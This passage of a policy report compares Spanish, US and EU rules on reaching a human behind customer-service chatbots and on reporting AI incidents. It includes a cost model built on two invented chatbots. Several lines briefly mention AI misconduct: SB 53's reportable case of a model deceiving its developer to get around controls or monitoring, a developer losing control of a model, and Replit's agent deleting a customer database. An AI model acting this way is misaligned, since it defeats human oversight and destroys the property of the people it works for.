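The law also makes it harder for a company to drop a complaint. Each complaint gets a reference number, and the customer can ask for a written receipt. The company must give a reasoned answer within 15 working days, or five days if the complaint is about a bill. It can't close a case just because the deadline has passed, unless the delay is the customer's fault. This is stricter than the AI vendors' practice of counting 72 hours of silence as a resolution. But the law treats an incomplete complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't complete it in the time allowed.

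Companies must measure their service every year, publish the results and hire an accredited auditor to check that no measurement is off by more than 5%. Such an audit could have caught the errors in the IRS's chat statistics. It wouldn't necessarily catch wrong answers, because the required measurements cover things like response times and deadlines. Companies must also survey customers about their satisfaction and identify the causes of dissatisfaction. They can't send the survey until they have resolved the case, so someone who gave up on a chatbot may never receive it.

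Most breaches carry light penalties. The law classes them as minor, and Spain's general consumer law sets fines for minor breaches at €150 to €10,000, or more if the company profited. At Gartner's median cost per contact, €10,000 would pay for fewer than 1,000 contacts with staff.

Banks and phone companies, two of the heaviest users of automated service, mainly follow rules specific to their sectors. The articles on evaluation, audits and penalties don't apply to banks, which already answer to financial supervisors. A phone company may have a machine answer callers first, as long as it "ultimately" lets them reach a person.

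The law entered into force on 28 December 2025, but companies have a year to adapt, until 28 December 2026 (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*). The preamble still mentions a six-month period, but the binding text sets it at twelve months.

### American proposals and a narrower European right

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would require businesses to disclose at the start of a contact that they are using AI, and to transfer customers "immediately" to a person in the United States on request. Every business would have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission each year whether it had complied. The bill sets no maximum wait and requires no audit. It covers only for-profit organisations, so it wouldn't help people who call the IRS or Social Security.

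Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bill in July 2025. *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview*, on the bill tracker PolicySoup, still listed it in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has proposed a different rule in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026). The rule would let customers of phone, cable and satellite companies transfer from a foreign call centre to an American one. Companies would report waiting times and dropped calls, and the FCC would track complaints about customer service. But the proposal isn't aimed at AI and wouldn't give callers stuck with a bot a general right to reach a person. The Communications Workers of America, a union, objected that a modern policy must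 include that right, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*.

The proposal could even encourage companies to use more bots. According to the FCC, a customer service worker earns about $46,000 a year in the United States and $5,000 in the Philippines. A company that had to move calls back to the United States would have more reason to automate them, and the FCC itself asks whether AI could offset some of the cost.

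The FCC adopted the proposal for public comment in March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC* disputes the agency's legal authority to issue one.

The European Union has a narrower right. Under a 2023 directive that member states have had to apply since June 2026, consumers buying financial services online from a seller that uses tools such as chatbots can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on which the European Commission consulted in 2025, might include a broader right.

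### What a right to a person would cost

When users have a right to reach staff, the operator pays for some failures that users would otherwise bear alone. Each user who notices a failure and asks for a person costs the operator about $13.50, based on Gartner's median, and an employee hears what went wrong.

Companies object that such rules raise prices or lengthen queues for everyone. Bagg, Aqua and colleagues (2026) warn in a law firm alert that the FCC's rules would substantially raise costs. In *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, Mitchell (2025) reports that analysts worry the Senate bill could create more problems than it solves.

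We can use the two invented chatbots from the start of this report to gauge how strong the cost objection is. Version A fails 20,000 of 100,000 users, and version B fails 4,000. Suppose neither operator used to let users reach staff, but both now do. Assume that three-quarters of the users who notice a failure ask for a person, as do a fifth of those the bot would have served correctly. (At Klarna, about 30% of customers didn't use the assistant.) Assume also that staff solve every problem they receive, which saves $30 for each user who reaches them after a failure.

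| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a failure who reach staff | 13,500 | 1,500 |
| Other users who ask for a person | 16,000 | 19,200 |
| Extra staff cost | $398,000 | $279,000 |
| Harm to users avoided | $405,000 | $45,000 |

The right to reach a person roughly pays for itself with version A. With version B, it costs about six times as much as the harm it avoids, because most of the people who reach staff didn't need to. These estimates leave out anything those people gain from talking to a person, and the $60,000 a year lost by the 2,000 users who never noticed version B's failures. Those losses would end if the new reports led to a fix, but even with that saving included, the cost is more than twice the benefit.

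The right to reach a person gives both operators more reason to fix their bots. Staff contacts caused by failures would cost version A's operator about $182,000 a year, far more than the $50,000 fix. They would cost version B's operator about $20,000 a year, so the fix would take two and a half years to pay for itself.

An operator could avoid much of the extra cost by requiring users to try the bot first, as Spain lets phone companies do. But users could then get stuck in the "doom loops" that bank customers complained about.

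Whether customers face higher prices or longer queues depends on how the rule treats waiting. Spain's time limit pushes companies to hire enough staff, and they may pass the cost on to customers. Under the Senate bill, a company might claim to have transferred a caller "immediately" even if the caller then joined a long queue. The FCC would require that transferred callers wait no longer than callers sent straight to an American centre, but a company could comply by making both groups wait an hour.

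### Which AI incidents companies must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports whether or not a customer complains. Both laws apply to particular companies and particular kinds of harm:

| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
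| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| When it applies | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Since 1 January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and those that serve as safety components in certain products. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

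- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A business that uses a high-risk system must also tell the provider about a serious incident. This could help the makers of coding agents hear about late faults, but most coding agents aren't high-risk.

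The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty should start on those dates too. The law firm Abreu Advogados notes that providers of systems supervised solely by the EU's AI Office will report directly to that office.

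Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
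2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Only the fourth kind of incident requires a report before anyone has been hurt.

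### Three failures under both kinds of rule

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund to 10,000 people, who lose $60 each, or $600,000 in total. Many will discover the mistake when the airline refuses to pay, as Jake Moffatt did. Under Spain's law they could reach a person, and hundreds of numbered complaints about the same answer would be hard to miss. But if the chatbot had wrongly denied that a refund was available, most would never have applied, so a right to speak to staff would have revealed little.

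Neither incident law would require a report in either case. A refund chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, and nobody has died or been injured. The AI Act's two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement" also applies only to high-risk systems.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a firm's customer database, much as Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's. The firm will probably notice quickly, but Spain's law and the Senate bill protect consumers, so neither would give the firm a right to reach a person at the agent's maker. Article 73 would require a report only if the agent was a high-risk system and the loss counted as serious harm to property. SB 53 wouldn't require one, because the loss falls far short of $1 billion and nobody was hurt. But if the database held personal data, EU privacy law would require the firm to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the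 loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A death is much more likely to reach an authority, but even that isn't certain:

| Failure | Spain's customer-service law | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answer to 10,000 people | Visible if enough people notice | No report | No report |
| Agent deletes one firm's data | No right to a person | Report only if high-risk and the harm is serious | No report |
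| One death | Little help | Report if the system is high-risk | Report only in some cases |

Article 73 will require a report within ten days if a hospital's high-risk system contributes to a patient's death. It probably won't apply if a general chat assistant gives fatally bad medical advice, although the developer may have to report the death to the AI Office under the duty for the most capable models. SB 53 would cover a single death if the developer had lost control of the model or someone had tampered with its weights, but probably not if the death resulted from bad advice by a model that was otherwise working normally.

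Both incident laws judge severity one incident at a time, so 10,000 small losses don't add up to a reportable incident. Lawmakers could add a trigger based on the number of people affected, such as requiring a report when a single fault gives more than 1,000 people wrong information about money. The authorities would receive more reports, many of them trivial, and the rule would still depend on the company discovering the fault.

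The reporting deadlines start only when a company knows about an incident. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform in use. This data could reveal failures that no user noticed, but the requirement doesn't cover ordinary customer-service bots.

### Whether these rules lead to fixes

There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules has changed what operators fix. Spain's adaptation period hasn't ended, the American proposals aren't law, and the AI Act's high-risk rules don't take effect for another year. Developers' reports under SB 53 are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The summaries may show how many incidents developers reported but not whether they fixed the causes.

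An older American rule requires cable companies to answer calls within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time under normal conditions. But the FCC notes that companies don't have to measure their answer times unless complaints show a "clear failure to comply". If frustrated customers stop complaining, the company has no duty to find out how long they wait. The FCC also cites surveys in which subscription television, including satellite, ranked second to last in customer satisfaction among 41 products and services. Service might have been worse without the rule, so the ranking doesn't prove that the rule failed.

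Spain's law would be easier to study because it applies to some companies and not to others of similar size. Researchers could ask the same questions of chatbots at retailers just above and just below the size limits, much as the inspector general's auditors did with the IRS chatbot. They could then report the wrong answers to both groups and repeat the questions three and six months later. If the law works, companies above the limits should correct more of their mistakes than companies below them. Ideally, researchers would have started before companies began preparing for the law, but a comparison started now could still show which group corrects more reported mistakes.
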